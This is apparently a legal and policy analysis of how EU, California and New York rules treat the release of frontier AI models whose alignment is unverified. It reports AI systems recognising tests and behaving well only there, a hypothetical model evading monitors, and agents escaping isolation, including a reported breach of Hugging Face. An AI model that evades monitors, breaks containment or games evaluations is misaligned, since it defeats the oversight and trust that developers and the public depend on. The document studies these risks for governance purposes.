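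The Commission could invoke the precautionary principle. In *Pfizer Animal Health*, a 2002 case about an antibiotic in animal feed, an EU court upheld a ban although the science was unsettled, but it also held that a purely hypothetical risk cannot justify one. Given the incidents of 2026, misalignment in an advanced model is more than hypothetical. That is much more doubtful for a particular model with a clean record, and under Article 93 the Commission has to make the case. Under the Code's own commitment, by contrast, the developer has to ensure that the risk is acceptable.

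A fine for the original release would be harder still. Article 101 allows one only if the company infringed the rules intentionally or negligently, or defied a request. The Office could argue that the company failed to mitigate the risk under Article 55(1)(b), even if it followed the Code. But the Commission approved the Code as adequate and told signatories that it would judge them by their adherence, so a company that followed every measure does not look negligent. Pointing to the limits of current technique is therefore a fairly good defence against a fine, though it would not help much against withdrawal.

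The company's compliance also affects how quickly the Commission can act. The Commission can use urgent interim measures to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, but only if there is an apparent infringement. If the developer seems to have complied, the Commission would probably have to carry out an evaluation first, and the model could stay on sale in the meantime.

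## Risk acceptance criteria that developers set for themselves

Commitment 4 of the Code requires a signatory to decide whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, and allows it to go ahead only if it decides that they are. This contradicts the sufficiency argument's assumption that a developer has no duty beyond using the best methods.

Risk acceptance criteria are the closest the Code comes to a risk limit, but the developer sets the criteria, measures its own model against them and decides whether the model passes.

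### From risk tiers to a decision

Measure 4.1 requires developers to divide systemic risks into tiers. A tier is a level of risk that the developer describes mainly by what a model can do, such as "can finish a week-long software project without help". Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer may use another kind of criterion, but Samwald and colleagues do not extend that option to the Code's four specified risks, which include loss of control.

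The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities, the Code's term for what a model tends to do. The Code lists misalignment with human intent as a propensity, so a developer can write a full set of loss-of-control tiers without mentioning alignment. The requirement that tiers be measurable gives developers a reason to leave alignment out, because capabilities are much easier to measure than propensities.

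The developer must then justify how its use of the tiers "ensures" that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Capability tiers can be enough for a weak model, which could not escape human control even if it tried. For a strong model, the developer needs evidence that the model would not try, or that safeguards would stop it.

Safeguards can work even on a model whose alignment nobody has verified. Measure 5.1 gives examples such as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, limiting who may use it, and defending against a model that tries to subvert its other safeguards. It also lists techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about behaviour, which would come close to verification if anyone had them for a frontier model. A developer without such techniques can still keep the model off the internet and monitor its behaviour. The Code therefore requires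 acceptable risk rather than verified alignment as such, and containment is a legitimate way to meet that requirement, provided the developer tests whether it works.

Developers also have to add a safety margin. The Code doesn't specify its size, but it must be appropriate to the risk and allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong, and that the safeguards fail. The Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one factor to consider. Anthropic would therefore have to take into account that it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between June and September 2026.

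Developers can apply a safety margin to capabilities fairly easily, by acting as if a model had reached the next tier slightly before it does. A margin for alignment is harder to set. A lift engineer multiplies a known load, but developers don't know a model's true rate of misbehaviour if the model recognised that it was being tested. If the measured rate has little to do with the true rate in use, doubling it gives no protection.

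Measure 4.2, which contains the rule on when a developer may proceed, covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. If the developer has not concluded that the risks are acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't be able to conclude this, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess the risks again. An undecided developer has not determined that the risks are acceptable, so it has to stop. The measure has no exception for a developer that has already tried every known technique.

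The developer must also give the AI Office its reasons. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification, including the safety margins, and an account of how the developer reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It might write, for example, that its conclusion depends on the model's written reasoning being honest. If later research shows that it isn't, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report. The requirement to state these conditions is probably the most useful part of the Code for anyone who has to check the decision, because the developer must say in advance what would invalidate its justification.

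### How one judgement can carry over to later models

Appendix 2 reduces the work required for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The earlier model qualifies if the developer completed the Code's process, judged the risk acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, as long as there are no other reasonable grounds for doubt. The Code does not require anyone to have established that the earlier model is safe, or the Office to have agreed with the report.

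Models that were on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as references without going through the process, if there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. The chairs' statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in the EU at that time.

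A developer can use the shortcut only if it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the developer must not know of any other difference, such as in the model's propensities, that would foreseeably raise the risk. If these conditions are met, the developer can release the new model without testing by independent outside evaluators and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. It can also skip the six-monthly report updates and the public summary of its report.

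A developer's unverified judgement that one model's risk is acceptable could carry over to another model. For example, a developer might accept the risk of its best model in March, largely because the model behaved well in tests that it often recognised. In June, the developer trains a cheaper model by a new method and gets the same benchmark scores. The new method has made the cheaper model less aligned, but the developer does not notice because this model also recognises the tests and behaves well in them. The developer then relies on its March judgement to release the cheaper model without an outside evaluation.

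A new flagship model will normally score higher than its predecessor, so it cannot use the shortcut and must go through the full process. The danger comes mostly from models that are equally capable but trained differently. Small increases could also add up, because the appendix does not clearly prevent a developer from using a model that qualified for the shortcut as the reference for the next one. The developer must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in the comparison, but the Code again does not specify how wide.

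If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. The appendix does not require the developer to take the later model off the market in the meantime, although Measure 4.2 might.

### What the companies' own frameworks require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the public summary of the framework the company maintains under the Code. It defines three tiers for loss of control. In the lowest tier, a model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. In the middle tier, a model roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection by various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the top tier, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring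 can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

The middle tier covers models that can defeat the usual tests of their behaviour. Good test results therefore become less informative just as models become capable enough for the results to matter.

OpenAI's cautious rule for missing evidence covers only capabilities. The company says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It must then decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, which under its framework depends on the scale and probability of harm and the sufficiency of the safeguards. For this decision, the framework has no comparable rule for a model whose alignment nobody can establish. It describes severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion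 of damage from a single incident, but gives no figure for the probability of such harm that would be too high. OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk until further mitigations have sufficiently reduced that risk.

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

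In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model from training to release. According to a summary in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop the training or withhold the release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it acknowledges that alignment alone cannot yet be trusted to prevent harm.

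Containment can also fail. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But a model leaves isolation before its public release, when OpenAI's staff start using it in their work and it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. The company then relies more on alignment, monitoring and controls around the model. It runs alignment tests before staff start using the model and more before public release, but a model can recognise those tests too.

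Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy had a simpler rule. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the policy set capability levels and the mitigations each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. On that description, a model failed the test if evidence of its safety was missing.

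Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", citing competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap for the company, and rules for Risk Reports and their external review. Anthropic now makes its case about risk in documents such as the August report, which called severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely". Semafor describes the new system as involving more flexible responses.

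Anthropic also signed the Code, though, and Measure 4.2 contains a duty to stop that does not depend on what competitors do. Dropping a voluntary promise does not cancel that duty. But outsiders have lost a way to tell when Anthropic ought to stop, because reasonable people can disagree about the argument in a Risk Report, whereas a binary trigger is either met or not. The change still has some merit, since a company that promises to stop unless it is certain, and expects never to be certain, will eventually have to stop or stretch the meaning of "certain".

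The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was more like OpenAI's. A model reached the first level for this risk when its situational awareness and stealth were good enough that, without further mitigations, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company suggested automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a response. For models able to evade such monitoring, it left the response to future research.

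xAI chose a number. Under its framework of August 2025, it accepted a loss-of-control risk for deployment if the model's dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it believes. This is measurable, and a model can clearly fail it. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and it is hard to see why a rate just under half would make the risk of losing control acceptable. A figure like this can satisfy the part of Measure 4.1 that requires measurable criteria and still fall well short of the part that requires a justification.

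### One model under two frameworks

The treatment of missing evidence matters a great deal, as a hypothetical model called Heron illustrates. Heron can do expert-level software work on its own for days. Its developer runs 10,000 alignment tests. Heron seriously misbehaves in three of them and writes that it may be in a test in 4,500. In another 1,000 trials, the developer instructs Heron to sneak forbidden actions past a monitoring system, and it succeeds in 40.

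Under a strict framework, the developer has to show that its model, Heron, would not try to escape control in real use, or that the safeguards would catch at least 99% of its attempts. Tests that Heron can recognise as tests do not count as evidence of how it would behave in use. Under a lenient framework, the risk is acceptable unless Heron misbehaves seriously in more than one in 1,000 tests.

| What the Code requires | Strict framework | Lenient framework |
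|---|---|---|
| Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Three tiers; Heron is in the middle one | Three tiers; Heron is in the middle one |
| Safety margin | Safeguards must catch 99.5% instead of 99% | Limit of 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 |
| Acceptance decision | Safeguards catch 96%: not acceptable | 3 in 10,000 runs: acceptable |
| Action under Measure 4.2 | Hold back, add safeguards, reassess | Release |
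| When the reasons would fail | Safeguards catch less than 99.5% | Misbehaviour in use exceeds 1 in 2,000 |

The developer with the strict framework removes Heron's open internet access and requires a person to approve any action that Heron cannot undo. In a new round of 1,000 attempts, one succeeds. The developer accepts the risk and releases this restricted version. By then, its competitor with the lenient framework has been selling the unrestricted version for two months.

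Both developers have formally followed the Code. Each has set tiers and a margin, justified them, and stated when the justification would fail, and neither has hidden a result. The lenient file may even look better, because it reports only three failures in 10,000, while the other reports that a monitoring system missed 40 attempts.

The AI Office could tell the two frameworks apart by asking how each would treat a model far worse than Heron, one that is badly misaligned and recognises every test. Such a model would misbehave in none of the 10,000 runs, so it would do better than Heron under the lenient framework. Measure 4.1 requires the developer to justify how its criterion ensures that the risk is acceptable, and a criterion that the most dangerous model passes most easily cannot ensure this. The strict framework at least depends on what the model can do when told to try. A model could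 still hold back in the monitoring trials and make the safeguards look better than they are, but developers have more ways to draw out a hidden ability than a hidden intention.

The text of the Code favours the strict approach, though not conclusively. The safety margin must account for the assessment's limitations, and halving the permitted rate of misbehaviour does not address the relevant limitation, which is that Heron suspected a test in 45% of the runs. Under Appendix 3, a developer that looks for a qualified outside evaluator and cannot find one must consider the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It would be odd if missing evidence of alignment did not also count against a model.

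The Office would also have the material to ask about this. Developers must supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and many more on request, so an official who read Heron's transcripts would soon come across its remarks about being tested. The official could then check whether the developer had listed test recognition among the conditions under which its reasons would fail. If it had, that condition would already have been met, and if it hadn't, the Office could ask why it was left out.

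*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, suggests another way to expose the gap. It works through an example that treats deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to be aligned, as a separate hazardous event. A developer that had to argue against this event specifically could not rely on a low rate of misbehaviour, because a deceptive model would also produce a low rate.

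This work requires staff who can read such files critically and compare them across companies. In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's drafting groups wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the Office's work. An official without that knowledge would probably find the lenient file easier to approve.

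### Whether developers should set the criteria

The usual argument for letting developers set the criteria is that a developer knows how it trained the model, has seen early versions fail, and can test it without safeguards. It can also fit the criteria to its product, for example by relying on monitoring if it sells access through its own servers rather than publishing the model for download. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that risk governance in such a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", which is easier to achieve with a company policy than with a statute. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, which suggests that legislators found parts of them useful.

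There is also no agreed metric that a regulator could impose instead, so a number set by the EU in 2025 might well have been as arbitrary as xAI's. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, but also plans to develop standards with other leading developers "with or without government support". The chairs who drafted the Code acknowledge difficult trade-offs but still consider their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

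Developers sometimes know their models less well than this case assumes. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An outside regulator would probably not have known better, so the incident mainly supports wide margins, but it also weakens the claim that the developer's own judgement deserves deference.

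Money is a more persistent problem. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that commercial interests can get in the way of caution when companies decide how much risk to impose on everyone else. Drawing on other assessments of the companies' risk management, it wrote that nearly all of them appeared not to have defined their thresholds for acceptable risk. Caution can also be expensive. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the breach adds about 20% to the computing cost, and a company that writes such monitoring into its criteria has to pay for it.

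CSET sees some protection in the Code's requirement that developers define their criteria in advance, which keeps them from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. But this protection is limited, because a developer needs an approved framework only two weeks before the model goes on the market and may update it later if it records how and why. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy in the three months after February 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, the internal policy that sets its capability thresholds, after concluding that Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. Companies can have good reasons for such changes, and OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training. Still, a threshold is a weak constraint if the company can revise it as its model gets close, and the AI Office would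 have to check the changelog for such revisions.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments when it changed its policy, and that some have stopped giving any weight to safety promises from AI companies. But a standard that a company sets for itself can evidently stop a release, at least when the company wants it to. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

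A company can sign the Code without wanting it to work. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, gave failing marks to xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. xAI and Mistral have both signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The grades cover much more than acceptance criteria, so they don't prove that either company's criteria are inadequate, but they make it hard to trust every signatory equally.

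The case for developer-set criteria is strongest for the tiers, because setting them requires detailed knowledge of a model, and much weaker for the rule on missing evidence. The AI Office could say in guidance, without an agreed metric or special knowledge of Heron, that good behaviour in tests a model can recognise is not enough to make a loss-of-control risk acceptable. Developers could still choose their own tiers and safeguards, but they would have to show that the safeguards work on a model that might be misaligned, or wait until they could show that their model isn't misaligned.

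## California and New York: developers held to their own published frameworks

The Code lets a developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk but requires it to justify them to the AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act require less. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither law sets a minimum for what they must commit to in it. Neither law uses the phrase "state of the art". Both hold each developer mainly to its own practice, which ties the legal duty to current practice more directly than the Code does.

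### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

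Another of the ten items is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This is the closest SB 53 comes to a state-of-the-art clause, but it is much weaker than the Code's. An industry consensus is what competitors already accept, and the Code's forefront lies beyond that. The developer also only has to describe its approach to best practices, so a framework explaining that the company finds few of them useful might satisfy the text.

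The legislature's findings help to explain why California holds developers to their own published frameworks. According to the findings, the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. California made this voluntary practice compulsory without evaluating the frameworks' content.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer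 or user. The definition determines which dangers a framework must cover, but it does not set a risk limit, because it does not specify how likely such an incident may be before the developer has to stop.

For each new model, SB 53 requires the developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That is a fair description of dangerous misalignment, but SB 53 only requires the developer to report it, not to withdraw the model.

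Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest of the large developers, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the AI Act's maximum fine.

SB 53 requires no licence, no government approval before release and no independent audit. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes it as a "very light-touch approach" that is much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

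### Releasing a model with unverified alignment in California

Under SB 53, a developer may release a model whose alignment nobody can verify, unless its own framework rules this out. If the developer with the strict framework had released the hypothetical model Heron before fixing its safeguards, California could have fined the developer. Its competitor, with the lenient framework, could lawfully release the same model. If a company's framework said only that the company would weigh the evidence and decide, it would be hard to show that the company had violated it.

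A developer in California therefore hardly needs the sufficiency argument, because it only has to show that it followed its own published framework, not that nobody could have done better.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. The company gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law was one of them, but Anthropic could have been fined if it had kept the commitment in its framework and then failed to pause. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 sets no standard that the justification must meet.

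The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that announced it had verified its model's alignment would risk violating it. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which probably protects a carefully argued claim that such a risk is "very unlikely".

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex without extra measures that the framework required. OpenAI said it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that the disagreement was partly about whether the model had the degree of autonomy that would trigger those measures. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that the model lacked that autonomy, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before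 the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

SB 53 has no rule on whether that kind of doubt counts against a release. The rule has to come from OpenAI's framework, and a company that writes its own framework can leave the rule out.

### The ban that New York's legislature passed

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). It barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders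 to repeat them.

Under that bill, a developer that followed its framework and used the best methods in the world could still have broken the law if the remaining risk was unreasonable. Step 4 of the sufficiency argument assumes that there is no additional duty of this kind.

It is less clear how the ban would have affected alignment in practice, because the bill did not define "unreasonable". A developer could have argued, much as under Article 9 of the AI Act, that it is reasonable to take a risk nobody can reduce. The attorney general could have replied that the developer could always have waited or released the model with tighter restrictions. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, because the ban did not mention technical feasibility.

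But the attorney general would also have had to prove that the release would create such a risk, with the same shortage of evidence that the Commission faces under Article 93. The ban would have worked much better against models that could be shown to be dangerous than against those whose safety nobody could establish.

The version that became law is the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed and replaced the earlier text. The table compares both versions with SB 53.

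| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on release | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | No disclosure statement on file | None |
| Safeguards | Appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | As in the developer's framework | As in the developer's framework |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
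| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Injunctions (court orders to act or stop) | Yes | Not provided for | Not for breaches of the framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

The amended Act keeps one flat prohibition, which bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, but doesn't have to address whether the model is safe. A new state office may add reporting requirements by regulation, but the Act gives it no express power to block a release because of risk.

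Otherwise, the Act follows SB 53 closely, with the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same duty to comply with a published framework. It requires slightly more explanation, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. As in California, a developer can lawfully release a model with unverified alignment if its own framework allows this.

### Why New York dropped the ban

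Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). City & State New York (2025) reported that she had opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and that legislators strengthened it in a few places. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

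Hochul's official reason was that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as she wrote in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The libertarian Reason Foundation had made this objection more pointedly in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, complaining that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to determine what an unreasonable risk was.

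Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in New York City, had another reason to support the alignment with California, welcoming it as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" for firms that operate in several states. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

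The objection about vagueness has some merit. A developer could have faced a $10 million penalty without knowing which risks counted as unreasonable, and on alignment nobody could have told it. But instead of removing the standard, lawmakers could have asked the new office to define unreasonable risk by regulation, or to list kinds of evidence that a developer must have before release. The argument about a patchwork of state laws explains why New York would want the same rule as California, but not why the shared rule should contain no limit on risk.

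### Whether disclosure can do the work of a limit

Supporters of these laws reply that publication makes developers safer even without a ban, because it creates evidence and lets the public put pressure on them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law's supporters have generally described it as a first step.

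Events in 2026 partly support them. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI in February only because OpenAI had published a framework to compare with its conduct. The group accused OpenAI again in September, over the Astra models, claiming that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Without SB 53, both complaints would have been about broken promises rather than possible violations of the law.

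SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company has fully complied with its framework. This could matter a good deal for alignment, because the people most likely to notice that a model behaves well only in tests work for its developer. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

Public pressure depends on outsiders being able to tell a strict framework from a lenient one, and on someone checking the developer's account of what it did. Neither California nor New York requires an independent check. A similar Illinois law, enacted in 2026, will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who checks compliance will more easily find that a developer broke its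 framework than that the framework was too weak to begin with.

California's largest case so far goes beyond a company's published framework. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, after assuring the public of strict control and constant oversight. The state is using the company's public statements as evidence against it, much as supporters of disclosure hoped.

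The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those older laws allow a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas under SB 53 a developer that breaks its own framework faces only a fine. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so following a framework would not by itself defeat such a suit.

### What is in force in December 2026

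SB 53 has been in force since January. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under it yet.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. The state office that will administer it has opened registration, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

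President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but federal agencies can challenge one in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

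In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covers state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), so it could well reach both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed it or any other general pre-emption of state AI laws. If Congress did so without creating a similar federal duty, developers' frameworks would largely become voluntary promises again in the United States.

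## Machinery and medical devices: as safe as the state of the art permits

EU machinery law expressly allows a product to stay dangerous when nobody can make it safer. The California and New York laws contain no such allowance, though they set no limit on risk. Annex I of the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), known as the Machinery Directive, lists the essential health and safety requirements for most powered machines. Its third general principle makes these requirements mandatory, but if the state of the art is too limited for a manufacturer to meet their objectives, the manufacturer must design and build the machine to come as close to them as possible.

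The Directive supports the sufficiency argument more directly than any other text in EU product law. Step 3 of the argument relies on an old intuition that the law cannot demand the impossible, and the Directive makes this a written rule. It also supplies most of step 4. A machine meets the requirement if it comes as close to an objective as anyone can bring it, and Article 6 forbids member states to restrict the sale of compliant machines.

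*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, repeats the clause almost word for word. Neither Article 55 of the AI Act nor the Code contains anything like it. A lawyer for the AI Office could argue that EU legislators know how to excuse what is technically impossible and chose not to for the most capable AI models. The argument isn't conclusive, because the omission could have other causes, but the omission does make it harder to read such an excuse into the Code's duty to ensure that risks are acceptable.

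### How the Commission judges the state of the art

The Directive does not define the state of the art. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), which is not legally binding, says that a manufacturer has to use "the most effective technical means that are available at the time", provided the cost is reasonable. Whether the cost is reasonable depends on the total cost of that category of machine and on how serious the harm would be.

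Suppose a guard would add €300 to a machine that sells for €500. The manufacturer can probably leave it out if it only prevents bruises, but will almost certainly have to fit it if it prevents deaths, even if few customers will then buy the machine. The Commission gives no figures, but it describes the cost barrier for rejecting an existing solution to a fatal risk as "extremely high".

This standard is lower than the Code's in one important respect. The Commission does not expect manufacturers to use solutions that are still at the research stage or not generally available on the market, whereas the Code places the state of the art at the forefront of research. Most methods for detecting misalignment are research methods that are not commercially available. If the machinery definition applied to AI models, a developer might have to do very little about alignment.

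The machinery standard rises over time. When a better solution becomes available at a reasonable cost, a manufacturer that builds a series of machines to one design has to upgrade the design after a reasonable changeover period. This duty doesn't extend to machines it has already built, because the manufacturer can only take account of the state of the art at the time of construction. Under the Code, by contrast, a better test can reopen the safety case for a model already on the market.

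Harmonised standards are the benchmark. A manufacturer that prefers its own solution must show that this solution is at least as safe as the one in the standard. The European Commission regards these standards as a good indication of the state of the art when the standards bodies adopt them, but acknowledges that they can become outdated before their next revision, normally five years later.

### A saw with an exposed blade

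A bench saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a table, and the operator pushes the wood into it by hand. Its manufacturer starts with a risk assessment, which has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. The European Commission's examples of behaviour a manufacturer may have to plan for include carelessness, taking the easiest way to do a task, and acting under pressure to keep the machine running.

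The manufacturer then has to reduce the risks in a fixed order, beginning with the design. It cannot remove the hazard altogether, because a saw that cuts wood can also cut a finger. But it can put the motor, the belt and the lower half of the blade inside the frame, out of reach.

Guards come next. The Directive allows some moving parts to stay accessible where the operator has to work close to them. The manufacturer must fully guard the parts of the blade that don't cut, and fit an adjustable guard that restricts access to the rest. On a bench saw, this is usually a hood that rises just enough to let the wood through. The guard must be hard to bypass and must obstruct the view as little as possible, because operators tend to remove guards that get in their way.

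The guard leaves a gap where the wood meets the blade. The manufacturer must warn users about this residual risk, state whether operators need training, and specify any protective equipment. It may not use a warning in place of a guard it could have fitted.

Hand-fed circular saws are on a list of especially dangerous machines, so a manufacturer can certify one without an independent body only if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. After certification, the manufacturer attaches the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and sells the saw. The manufacturer has complied with the Directive even though the saw can still cut off a finger.

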